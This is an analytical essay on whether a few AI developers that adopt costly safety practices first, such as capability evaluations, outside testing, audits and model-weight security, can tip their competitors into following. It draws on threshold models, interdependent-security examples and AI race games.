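# How a few early adopters can spread costly safety practices among competing AI developers

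## Costly safety practices and why competing AI developers hold back

Frontier AI developers are companies that train some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Few companies can afford this. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also train large models, and the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek release models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

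Competing AI developers share many of the same customers and replace their models every few months. They acknowledge that future models could help someone start a pandemic or carry out a crippling cyberattack. Several practices reduce that danger, but all of them cost something. Some developers adopt them before their rivals do. An early adopter loses little ground if its rivals follow, but otherwise it bears a cost that they avoid.

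### What the practices involve

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that helped to develop such policies, describes how Anthropic runs these evaluations for biology. The company compares what people with a basic science education, funding and up to a year could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. For one 2025 model, it ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether the model could automate the work of acquiring pathogens, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

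Most of the cost of testing a model for dangerous capabilities is specialist time. Biologists and security researchers have to write the tasks, and engineers have to get the model to perform as well as it can, since a weaker effort would underestimate the danger. If the developer waits for the results before release, it also delays a finished product. The developer learns something about its own model, but the testing mainly benefits the people an attack would have harmed, few of whom are its customers.

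Outside testing gives the same job to people who do not work for the developer, so buyers and governments get independent evidence. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, jointly tested a Moonshot model. They used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that K3 fell well short of the leading US models but set a new high for models with open weights, and that its safeguards did not block requests for help with attacks. A developer that admits outside testers before release has to supply access and engineers and wait for findings that may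 embarrass it.

An audit examines the company, checking, for example, whether staff ran the tests it promised or whether as few people can access the model weights as it reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for external review of the company's risk reports, with rules on how reviewers are selected, when they review, and what they can access. Audits take up managers' time and expose confidential records. They also cause delay if a release must wait for an independent finding, as *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* proposes. Audits help outsiders believe an honest developer's claims, but that is worth money only if customers or regulators care whether those claims can be believed.

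Developers set out these practices in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and which safeguards the results trigger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with six large American developers as members, describes two thresholds applied in sequence. The first is a capability threshold, which marks an ability that could enable extreme harm, such as doctoral-level proficiency in biology. Once a model crosses it, the developer applies the second by judging whether its safeguards bring the remaining risk low enough to release the model or train it further. If they do not, the developer may hold the model back.

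Writing such a policy costs a developer little. The expense comes later, when a model crosses a threshold and the developer has to secure it, restrict it or stop developing it. METR's count of twelve companies' policies, as of March 2025, fits this pattern fairly well. All twelve included a provision for updates and eleven covered securing model weights, but only eight set conditions for halting a release and seven for halting development.

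The expense can also distort the testing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's revised framework, relays the company's argument that the old version gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause.

### Five levels of protection for model weights

Security has the most detailed scale of these practices. RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions. The dollar figures below are the attacker's budget for one operation, not the defender's spending.

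| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources behind one attack | Examples of what the defender adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, regular staff training, mandatory external reviews |
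| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
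| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | A completely isolated network, safeguards equivalent to those for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

RAND described the effort of protecting model weights in terms of time and disruption. It listed urgent measures, such as moving all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access, and judged most of them feasible within about a year if a company prioritised them. In 2024 none of these measures was fully in place across the industry. Defences against the most capable states (SL5) might take five years. RAND called SL5 impossible at the time and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

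Higher security levels disrupt work more. SL4 requires developers to give up far more productivity and convenience than lower levels do, though the experts disagreed about how much of that sacrifice is necessary. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied the scale to research secrets. The two lowest levels impose minimal burden, the third imposes noticeable constraints, and the top two would probably change how the organisation works. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops.

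Developers have a commercial reason to guard their model weights, because a thief can run a copy without paying to train it. RAND cited a training cost of nearly $200 million for one Google model of the time. This motive is plausibly enough to get a company to SL3, the security level meant to stop industrial spies and disgruntled employees, but I expect it to weaken above that level.

At SL4 and SL5, much of the danger is that a state will steal a model and use it against third parties, though the state could also hurt the developer by giving the weights to a competitor in its own country. RAND thought it unclear whether companies would build the strongest defences "without proactive solicitation".

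### The safety tax

The safety tax is what a developer gives up in money, speed or capability to make a system safer. Measuring it properly requires two versions of the same model, one with the precaution and one without. Moonshot has published such a comparison for K3.1 Pro, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, for the news site The Next Web. Moonshot removed cyberattack-related material from the model's training before opening its weights. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the version that had kept the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

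The cuts therefore reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by 9.5 percentage points. The model stayed competitive at ordinary programming, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cuts may have reduced its coding ability too, since these scores compare it only with rivals and not with its own uncut version.

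What did the 9.5 points buy? Moonshot made the cuts amid growing fear of AI-driven hacking, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported, and nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. But by Moonshot's count DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. An attacker choosing between the two would have had a 90.5% model without the cuts and has an 85.7% model with them. That is a loss of 4.8 points, about half of what Moonshot gave up. The other half protects nobody until DeepSeek makes cuts too. (Test scores are a crude proxy for danger, but the logic does not depend on the exact numbers.)

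### Who pays and who gains

Suppose a practice costs a developer *c*, spares the developer losses worth *b*, and spares everyone else losses worth *e*. Society gains if *b* + *e* is greater than *c*. The developer, looking only at its own accounts, ignores *e*. Competition adds a further cost, *L*, the business that it loses to rivals that skip the practice. A developer that cares only about profit therefore adopts if

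*b* > *c* + *L*

and it can turn down a practice whose total benefit is many times its cost.

Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an opinion piece in favour of a New York law on frontier AI, illustrates *L* with a simple example. Company A tests for six months. Company B tests for three, launches first and takes market share. Company A then cuts its testing to three months in the next cycle, then to two, then to one. This happens only if customers will switch for a few months' lead and don't much mind the shorter testing. Under those conditions, each company can cut its own testing even if it would prefer that everyone tested for longer.

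Economists call this a collective action problem. All would do better if all cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) applies the idea to AI companies and points to OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI anticipated the problem. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

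The same pressure affects how developers word their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a developer that holds itself to a fixed standard of risk could put itself at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. If it counts only the risk that its model adds to what is already available, the total risk can gradually rise. Anthropic has gone further and argued that falling behind is itself bad for safety. According to GovAI, the company expects that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. A company that believes this will count *L* as a harm to the public as well as to its shareholders. The argument may be sincere and even correct, but every developer can make it at the same time.

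Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, disputes this pessimistic view, arguing that competition to release better models has created strong incentives to build better tools for alignment (making models behave as people intend). He has a point where customers experience the failure themselves. A model that flatters its users or ignores instructions loses business, so *b* is large. But a customer who uses a model to write code won't notice whether it would also help a stranger make a pathogen. Most of the benefit of preventing severe misuse and theft by states is in *e*, which ordinary competition does little to reward.

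### The race to the top and the adoption problem

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 account of why the company revised its framework, describes two aims of the original. Anthropic wanted to make important safeguards a requirement for launching its own new models, and it hoped that the announcement "would encourage other AI companies to introduce similar policies". The company calls this a race to the top, in which developers are "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". In such a race, adopting a costly practice early makes the adopter safer and also changes what its rivals do.

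In an April 2025 post titled *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepts that competition can produce improvements. If customers complain about an untrustworthy model, its maker hurries out a fix, and rivals with the same fault come under pressure to match it. But he objects that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. That requires getting all relevant developers to adopt safe enough practices, which he calls the adoption problem. He notes that the race was slow even where it seemed to work, since Meta published a framework 17 months after Anthropic did. He proposes to "lift up the floor" with minimum safety practices.

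The distinction matters because some of these risks depend on the least careful developer. If five companies secure their weights and a sixth does not, a thief will target the sixth. K3.1 Pro and V4.1-Flash are a milder example of this problem. An early adopter can therefore raise the industry's average level of safety while leaving much of the danger in place. A fair test of early adoption has to measure how far the practice spreads as well as whether anyone follows.

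Three things might make a practice spread further, and each changes a different term in the developer's calculation. Adoption by rivals can shrink *L*, so it matters how many others must adopt before the next developer finds the practice worthwhile, and whether a few well-chosen companies are enough to start the rest. Buyers can raise *b* by refusing to deal with developers that skip the practice. Subsidies can lower *c* if someone other than the developer is willing to pay.

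## How a few adopters can tip a whole group

Some companies will adopt a costly practice whatever their rivals do, some will wait until a few rivals have adopted it, and some may never adopt it voluntarily. Sociologists and economists have modelled groups like this since the 1970s, using rioters, hockey players and airlines as examples. In these models, one or two members can sometimes lead everyone else to follow, but a very small change in the group can also stop the process almost as soon as it starts.

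### Thresholds and gaps

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) studied choices between two options whose costs and benefits depend on how many other people choose each one. He gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person finds it worthwhile to act too.

His main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square who might riot. The police are less likely to catch any one rioter when there are many, so cautious people wait for a larger riot before they join. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. Another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, and the person with a threshold of 1 joins in. Two people are now rioting, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

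If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe one as a radical mob and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer people's attitudes from the group's behavior. For example, if no AI developer follows an early adopter, the others may not be firmly opposed. The most willing of them may have needed to see two rivals adopt first.

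For the same reason, average willingness is a poor guide to how many people will join. Granovetter also tried crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds cluster tightly around 25, few people are willing to start, and the riot stops at about six. Once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number of rioters jumps to nearly 100, because the wider spread includes enough people with low thresholds to draw in almost everyone else.

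Chance also affects whether a few adopters can tip a group. Suppose people in a large city have thresholds for joining a riot that are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form there at random. More than a third of these crowds contain nobody who will riot alone, and about half end with one rioter or none. Half a dozen AI developers are a much smaller sample, so there is no reason to expect their thresholds to be spaced so that each adoption triggers the next.

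The stalled crowd is also the best case for seeding, which means getting a few chosen members to adopt first so that others follow. If a small payment persuades any one bystander to join the lone rioter, there are two rioters. The people with a threshold of 2 then join, and the cascade continues until everyone is rioting. By then the paid bystander sees 99 others rioting and would stay without the money, so the payment can end without stopping the riot.

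Real groups are more complicated because people watch some members more closely than others. Granovetter's team simulated crowds in which friends had more influence than strangers. A crowd that would have produced 100 rioters if everyone had equal influence most often produced only one rioter.

### A safety practice that nobody adopts alone

Granovetter took the idea of thresholds from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had used it to explain why a neighbourhood's racial make-up can change suddenly. If white residents prefer white neighbours, each departure gives those who remain another reason to leave. Once the share of nonwhite residents passes a critical level, the neighbourhood "tips" and the remaining white residents move out.

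Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, describes a case closer to AI safety. After a stick injured a hockey player's brain in 1969, *Newsweek* asked why players still didn't wear helmets. Some mentioned vanity, and many believed that a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage. One said he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't", but that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Another said he would start wearing one whatever anyone said, but Schelling noted that he hadn't.

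Whether a few determined players could have changed this depends on why the others held back. If the embarrassment fades as more players wear helmets, a small group could start a cascade. But if the edge from playing bareheaded leaves each player better off without a helmet, however many others wear one, volunteers cannot tip the league. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling showed that a large enough group of cooperators may still be better off than if nobody cooperated, but those who stay out do better still. Getting every player to wear a helmet in a prisoner's dilemma therefore takes a rule or a lasting reward.

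### When each adoption encourages the next

The economists Heal and Kunreuther (2010) worked out what has to be true for a group to tip. Their central condition, called increasing differences, is about a company's payoff from adopting minus its payoff from staying out. This difference must rise by at least some fixed amount, *r*, each time another company adopts. A practice with this property is a strategic complement.

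Heal and Kunreuther give the example of airbags in *Social Reinforcement* (2007), an earlier version of the same work. Mercedes-Benz first installed them in a few cars at a very high cost per car. As it and other manufacturers made them standard, mass production brought the price down, which gave the remaining manufacturers more reason to follow. Unleaded petrol spread between countries in a similar way, after the United States had paid for much of the redesign of engines and refineries.

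Suppose an AI developer adopts a safety practice only if its own benefit exceeds the direct cost plus the lost business (*b* > *c* + *L*). Adoption by rivals can raise *b* or lower *c* or *L*. If it affects only *L*, it can at most bring *L* down to zero, and the developer then adopts only if *b* > *c*. So removing competitive pressure is not enough to spread a practice whose direct cost to a developer exceeds its benefit, even if every rival has already adopted it. The strongest protection for model weights could easily be such a practice.

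When the condition holds, the group can have two equilibria, one in which nobody adopts and one in which everybody does. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their choice alone. A tipping set is a subset of the group whose adoption leaves universal adoption as the only equilibrium.

How large must a tipping set be? Let *D* be the largest loss that any company would suffer by adopting alone. If *m* others have adopted, each company's gain from adopting is at least

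*m* × *r* − *D*

and this is positive once *m* is greater than *D*/*r*. Suppose that staying out pays everyone 4 and that adopting pays the number of others who have adopted. Then *D* is 4 and *r* is 1, so five companies must go first. If staying out pays only 0.5, one is enough.

This is the reasoning behind Heal and Kunreuther's Proposition 1, which holds that a sufficiently large group with increasing differences and both equilibria always has a tipping set smaller than everyone but one. Their formula counts the company making the decision as well, so it requires a number greater than 1 + *D*/*r*. (The published formula subtracts the two payoffs in *D* in the wrong order. That makes the fraction negative and would imply that nobody needs to go first. The earlier steps of the proof support the version given here.)

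### One reluctant member out of ten

In an example from Heal and Kunreuther, ten agents, who could be people or companies, each choose whether to adopt a practice. Agent *i* gets a benefit of 0.91 × *i* from staying out, so agent 1 gets 0.91 and agent 10 gets 9.1. An agent that adopts gets a benefit equal to the number of other adopters. A lone adopter gets nothing, so nobody wants to go first.

Suppose a regulator makes agent 10 adopt. Agent 1 can now get 1 by adopting or 0.91 by staying out, so it adopts. Agent 2 then has two adopters to join and gets 2 instead of 1.82. Agent 3 gets 3 instead of 2.73. This continues up to agent 9, which gets 9 instead of 8.19, so agent 10's adoption leads all the others to adopt.

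But agent 10 gets 9 by staying and would get 9.1 by leaving, so universal adoption is not strictly an equilibrium with these numbers, though the article treats it as one. If agent 10 leaves, agent 9 has only eight others with it and gets 8, which is less than the 8.19 it would get by leaving, so it leaves too. Agent 8 would then get 7 by staying and 7.28 by leaving. The departures continue in this order until no adopters remain.

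So either a rule must keep agent 10 adopting or someone must keep paying it slightly more than 0.1. The payment would be worthwhile, because agents 1 to 9 get a total of 81 when everyone adopts and about 41 when nobody does.

Starting with a different agent achieves less. The same payoffs give these results for four possible first adopters, assuming that something holds the first adopter in place:

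| First adopter | What it gives up by adopting alone | Total adopters when the cascade stops | What it still gives up then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Agent 5 | 4.55 | 5 | 0.55 |
| Agent 9 | 8.19 | 9 | 0.19 |
| Agent 10 | 9.10 | 10 | 0.10 |

Agent 5, for example, brings in agents 1 to 4. Agent 6 would then get 5 from joining the five adopters, which is less than the 5.46 it gets by staying out, so it doesn't join. Because agent 5 adopted out of turn, each agent below it had one extra adopter to join. Agent 6 has no extra adopter, because agent 5 comes before it in the line anyway. The agent that is easiest to recruit doesn't start a cascade.

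Agent 10 would never join voluntarily, because it needs more than 9.1 others to adopt and there are only nine. Every tipping set must therefore include it. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) makes the same point about companies in general. If a company prefers to stay out whatever the others do, something outside the group has to change its behaviour.

The example also shows the limits of two general results. For agents 1 to 9, the *D*/*r* formula gives nine as the number of early adopters needed, although one is enough. The formula includes only the influence of the first adopters and leaves out the influence of those who follow. Heal and Kunreuther's Proposition 3 holds that, under certain symmetry conditions, the smallest tipping set consists of the agents with the most influence on others. All ten agents here have equal influence, so ranking them by influence would not identify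 agent 10. Anyone choosing which companies should adopt first needs to know how reluctant each company is as well as how much it influences the rest.

Heal and Kunreuther concluded in 2007 that subsidizing early adopters can change the overall outcome if the recipients form a tipping set or start a cascade. Otherwise, only the recipients and perhaps a few others will adopt.

### Unscreened baggage

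In problems of interdependent security, one organisation's risk depends on the precautions of others. Heal and Kunreuther came to this subject through airline security. In *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) recount how terrorists got a bomb onto Pan Am flight 103, which it destroyed over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988. They had checked the bag in Malta with a different airline, which had minimal security. Staff in Frankfurt and London then let the bag through without inspection because they assumed that Malta had inspected it.

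Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, use two airlines to show how such dependence can discourage both from taking precautions. The numbers are deliberately simple. Screening costs an airline 185, and an explosion costs it 1,000. Without screening, an airline has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. Screening catches every bomb in the bags that an airline checks in itself, but there is no time to screen bags arriving from the other airline. The expected cost to each airline is:

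| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline does not | 200 | 280 |

Screening saves an airline 15 if the other airline also screens, but costs it an extra 5 if the other does not. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both screen and one where neither does, even though each airline pays 185 in the first and 280 in the second.

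The reason is that a plane can blow up only once. If an airline's own bags are the only danger, screening them saves it an expected loss of 200. If an unscreened bag from elsewhere might destroy the plane anyway, the benefit falls to 180. Tipping is possible only because the cost of screening, 185, lies between these two figures. At a cost of 170, each airline would screen regardless of the other, and at 210 neither would. In this example, one airline's decision affects the other's only within the fairly narrow range of costs between 180 and 200.

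The 2004 paper adds an example with three unequal airlines, A, B and C. Screening costs A and B 85 each and C 200. C is also the most likely to pass a bomb on to the others. While nobody screens, screening is worth only 63 to A or B, so neither does it. If a regulator or trade association makes C screen, the benefit to A rises to 90 even if B does nothing, and the same is true for B, so both screen voluntarily.

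Screening alone at first raises C's expected cost from 352 to 390. After A and B follow, C's cost drops to 200, while theirs drop from 433 to 85. A and B could therefore afford to pay C to start. Once they have followed, C's expected cost would still be 200 if it stopped screening, so it has no incentive either to stop or to continue.

C can tip the others because it removes a large risk and because A and B were already close to screening. If screening had cost them 120 each, C's decision would have made them safer without changing what they did. The effect also depends on how exposed each airline remains after screening its own bags. El Al screened transferred bags as well as its own, so it relied much less on other airlines. Heal and Kunreuther compare this to vaccination, where other people's precautions make your own less necessary, and show that tipping cannot happen in such cases.

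### An experiment with committed minorities

These models show that tipping is possible. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether it happens in real groups. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Both partners earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not, according to the paper's *Supplementary Materials*. Participants saw only their own partner's answer, but every group soon settled on one name.

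The researchers had also placed confederates in each group. Once a name had taken hold, they all switched to a different one and kept using it whatever happened. The confederates made up less than 25% of the members in five groups and 25% to 31% in the other five.

All five of the smaller minorities, which made up at most 21% of their groups, failed. By the end, an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants in these groups were using the new name. The five larger minorities each converted most of the other participants. Those of 25% to 27% converted between 72% and 100% of the others, and the one of 31% converted everyone. In one matched pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

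This is good evidence that tipping points exist, but it doesn't mean that a quarter of an industry is enough. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. In their simulations, the critical share depends on how much people remember and which name they prefer. A minority of under 10% can succeed if participants value the new name twice as much as the old one, but it takes around 40% if they remember their last 100 encounters rather than about 12.

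AI developers differ from the participants in more basic ways. Both names cost the same to use, so once most of the group had switched, anyone who kept the old name lost money. A safety practice still costs *c* however many rivals adopt it, and the last company to hold out may profit from being the only one without that cost. The confederates also had nothing to lose by following instructions, while a company that adopts early has to pay for the practice and explain the lost business to its investors.

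A percentage also means little in an industry with half a dozen leading companies. One company out of six is 17% and two are 33%, and which two they are matters a great deal. The participants were interchangeable strangers who could not tell whom they were playing with, whereas AI developers know who their rivals are, can guess how they will respond, and may wait to see who moves first.

### Conditions for tipping

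The models and the experiment together suggest what to check before expecting a few early adopters to bring an AI safety practice into general use.

1. Each adoption must make the practice more attractive to the remaining companies, by raising *b* or by lowering *c* or *L*. If it makes the practice less attractive, early adopters give their rivals a reason to hold back.

2. A company must gain by adopting once all its rivals have done so. Any company that would still prefer to stay out is in the position of agent 10, and needs a lasting payment or a rule.

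3. The thresholds must have no gap that stops the cascade. With so few companies, this calls for an estimate of what each would need to see before it moved.

4. The first adopters must include any company that would never join voluntarily. Beyond that, the best candidates are those whose adoption does most to change the calculations of companies already close to adopting.

5. The first adopters must be able to bear their losses until others follow, or someone else must cover them. In the ten-agent example this is by far the larger expense, since agent 10 gives up 9.1 at the start and only 0.1 at the end.

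6. Companies must be able to tell whether their rivals have really adopted. Schelling observed that anyone can look around and see how many cars have snow tyres, but not how many carry tow chains. A developer's safety framework is similarly easy to read, while outsiders cannot easily check how many of its staff can copy the model weights. If companies respond only to what they can see, the published policy may spread without the costly practice behind it.

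7. Something must stop the early adopters from leaving, at least where others adopted because of them. Otherwise a single departure can undo the whole cascade.

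## When one AI developer's caution encourages or discourages its rivals

Whether AI developers meet the conditions for tipping depends on what they are competing for. When they compete for this year's customers, one careful developer can give its rival a reason to stay careless. Caution can spread when they race for a single large prize, but only if a careless developer is likely to ruin itself.

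### A race between two developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models AI development as a race of many rounds. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions (careful) or skips them (careless). Six quantities determine what it earns.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *c* | What a careful developer pays for precautions each round | 1 |
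| *b* | Revenue the market offers each round, which the developers share in proportion to their speed | 4 |
| *s* | Speed of a careless developer, if a careful one moves at 1 | 1.5 |
| *B* | Final prize for whoever finishes first | 10,000 |
| *p_r* | Chance that a developer that is always careless suffers a setback and loses everything | Varies |
| *p_fo* | Chance, each round, that customers find out about a developer's carelessness and buy nothing from it | Varies |

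(Here *b* is revenue. In the earlier formula, *b* > *c* + *L*, it stood for the losses that a practice spares the developer.)

Take the revenue first and leave out the prize and the setback. Two careful developers share 4 and each pay 1, so each earns 1. A careless developer is 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival and takes 60% of the market, or 2.4, unless customers find out. The careful one then gets the other 1.6, less its cost of 1. If customers do find out, it gets the whole 4, less 1. Averaging over these cases gives the following payoffs per round:

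| *p_fo* | Careful, rival careful | Careless, rival careful | Gain from care | Careful, rival careless | Careless, rival careless | Gain from care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2.4 | −1.4 | 0.6 | 2 | −1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.96 | +0.04 | 2.04 | 1.28 | +0.76 |

If customers never find out, carelessness earns 1.4 more whatever the rival does, so one developer's caution has no effect on the other's choice.

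At 0.5, the early adopter earns 1.8 and its careless rival earns 1.2. The rival doesn't follow, because it would earn only 1 if it became careful too. The early adopter's advantage comes from customers who leave the careless company, and a second careful company would have no such customers to gain. Safety is then a strategic substitute, meaning that one company's caution reduces the other's incentive to be careful. At 0.6, each company does better by being careful whether or not its rival is, so no early adopter is needed.

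The payoffs imply that a developer always gains more from care when its rival is careless, by exactly *p_fo*² × *b*/2. Customers spend the full *b* unless both developers are careless and customers find out about both. A developer that was careful in that round would have made the lost sales. Tipping requires a developer to gain more from care when its rival is careful, so it can't happen at any value of *p_fo* while only revenue counts. With these numbers, neither developer is careful when *p_fo* is below about 0.43, one is careful between 0.43 and 0.58, and both are careful above that.

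This depends on where disappointed customers go. If a scandal at one developer scares them away from both for that round, the gain from care is instead larger beside a careful rival, by the same *p_fo*² × *b*/2. When *p_fo* is 0.6, care would gain 0.04 beside a careful rival and lose 0.68 beside a careless one, so an adopter that stayed careful could bring the other along. The same logic applies to the airlines and their unscreened bags, since an airline's precautions are worth less if another's mistake can still destroy it. It would also apply to an AI accident that discredited the whole industry, but not to a scandal that sent customers to a competitor.

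### A short race for a large prize

When the race is short and the prize is so large that revenue along the way hardly matters, payoffs can be measured in units of *B*/2*W*, where *W* is the number of rounds a careful developer needs. Two careful developers who finish together then get 1 each per round. A careless developer beats a careful one, takes the whole prize in less time, and keeps it with probability 1 − *p_r*, so it gets 2*s*(1 − *p_r*) per round on average and the careful developer gets nothing. Two careless developers get *s*(1 − *p_r*) each.

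Both prefer joint caution to joint carelessness if 1 > *s*(1 − *p_r*), which means

*p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*

or 1/3 when *s* is 1.5. But a developer whose rival is already careful will follow only if 1 > 2*s*(1 − *p_r*), which means

*p_r* > 1 − 1/(2*s*)

or 2/3. Han and colleagues derive the 1/3 threshold themselves, while the 2/3 threshold is a further derivation from their published payoff matrix.

| *p_r* | Both careful | Both careless | Careless beside a careful rival | Effect of one developer that stays careful |
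| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | It gives its rival the prize |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | It gives its rival the prize, though both would prefer joint caution |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | Its rival becomes careful too |

Between 1/3 and 2/3, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. When one adopts caution, it becomes more attractive to the other, so the first tipping condition holds, but never attractive enough for the other to adopt it too. Above 2/3, a developer gains by joining a careful rival, so the second condition also holds. The first adopter must still survive a period in which it expects to win nothing, because in this race caution never benefits a developer whose rival is careless.

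Two-thirds is a very demanding threshold, because a developer has to believe that carelessness would more likely than not destroy its own winnings. Harm to outsiders doesn't count, so a model that could help start a pandemic may have a low *p_r* for its maker. Even if carelessness made a developer only slightly faster, the threshold would stay above one half, because a slight lead is enough to take the whole prize.

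More competitors make the problem worse. In the *N*-developer game, the last developer follows only if *p_r* exceeds 1 − 1/(*Ns*), which is 0.87 for five developers. A careful developer also wins nothing if even one other is careless, so nobody wants to be careful until everyone else is, and the tipping set is therefore everyone but one. With five developers and *p_r* at 0.9, the gain from care, in units of *B*/*W*, is −0.03 when no other developer is careful, −0.0375 when one is, −0.05 when two are and −0.075 when three are. It becomes positive, at +0.05, only when all four others are careful. Until then, each new adopter makes carelessness more tempting, because fewer careless developers are left to share the prize.

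Han and colleagues study a slightly different process, in which developers copy whoever is doing better. With two developers, caution wins out by imitation only when *p_r* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78, and with five the threshold rises to 0.94. They also find that the range in which developers would prefer joint caution but end up careless grows with the number of developers.

### Matching a rival's conduct

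A developer might do better by being careful only as long as its rival is. Han and colleagues include such a strategy, which starts out careful and then copies what the other did in the previous round. It makes no difference in a short race, where one careful round beside a careless rival is enough to lose the lead. In a long race, where the prize is too distant to matter, it does help. If customers never find out about carelessness, unconditional caution spreads by imitation only when *p_r* exceeds 0.64, whereas their formula puts the threshold for conditional caution at 0.25. (Their matrix spares the conditional developer any setback even after it has turned careless. Counting that risk raises the figure to 0.5.)

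People seem to play this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played the race in pairs, with the payoffs in the first row of the first payoff table. Careless players moved 1.5 steps per round instead of 1, and whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize worth far more than the payoff from any single round. A winner who had been careless could lose everything, and this risk rose with how often they had been careless, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

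Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants were no more careful at 90% than at 60%. The rival's last move did predict carelessness. For a participant who was level with the rival and had just been careful, the odds of a careless choice were 80% to 90% higher if the rival had just been careless. Participants were also more careless when they fell behind. The per-round payoffs give no reason to copy a rival, though the prize gives some reason to keep level.

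This suggests that rivals might imitate a visible early adopter, or a visible defector, more than their own payoffs alone would justify. The evidence is fairly weak because the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and because the players were individuals in a short online game with no investors to answer to.

### Well-connected players

In the basic race game, every developer competes equally with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated the same race on networks, where each player competes only with its neighbours. Each player occasionally compares its total payoff with a random neighbour's and tends to copy that neighbour if the neighbour earned more. Results on a regular grid barely differed from those in a fully connected group. Carelessness was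 much rarer on scale-free networks of 1,000 players, in which most players have a few links and a small number of hubs have very many.

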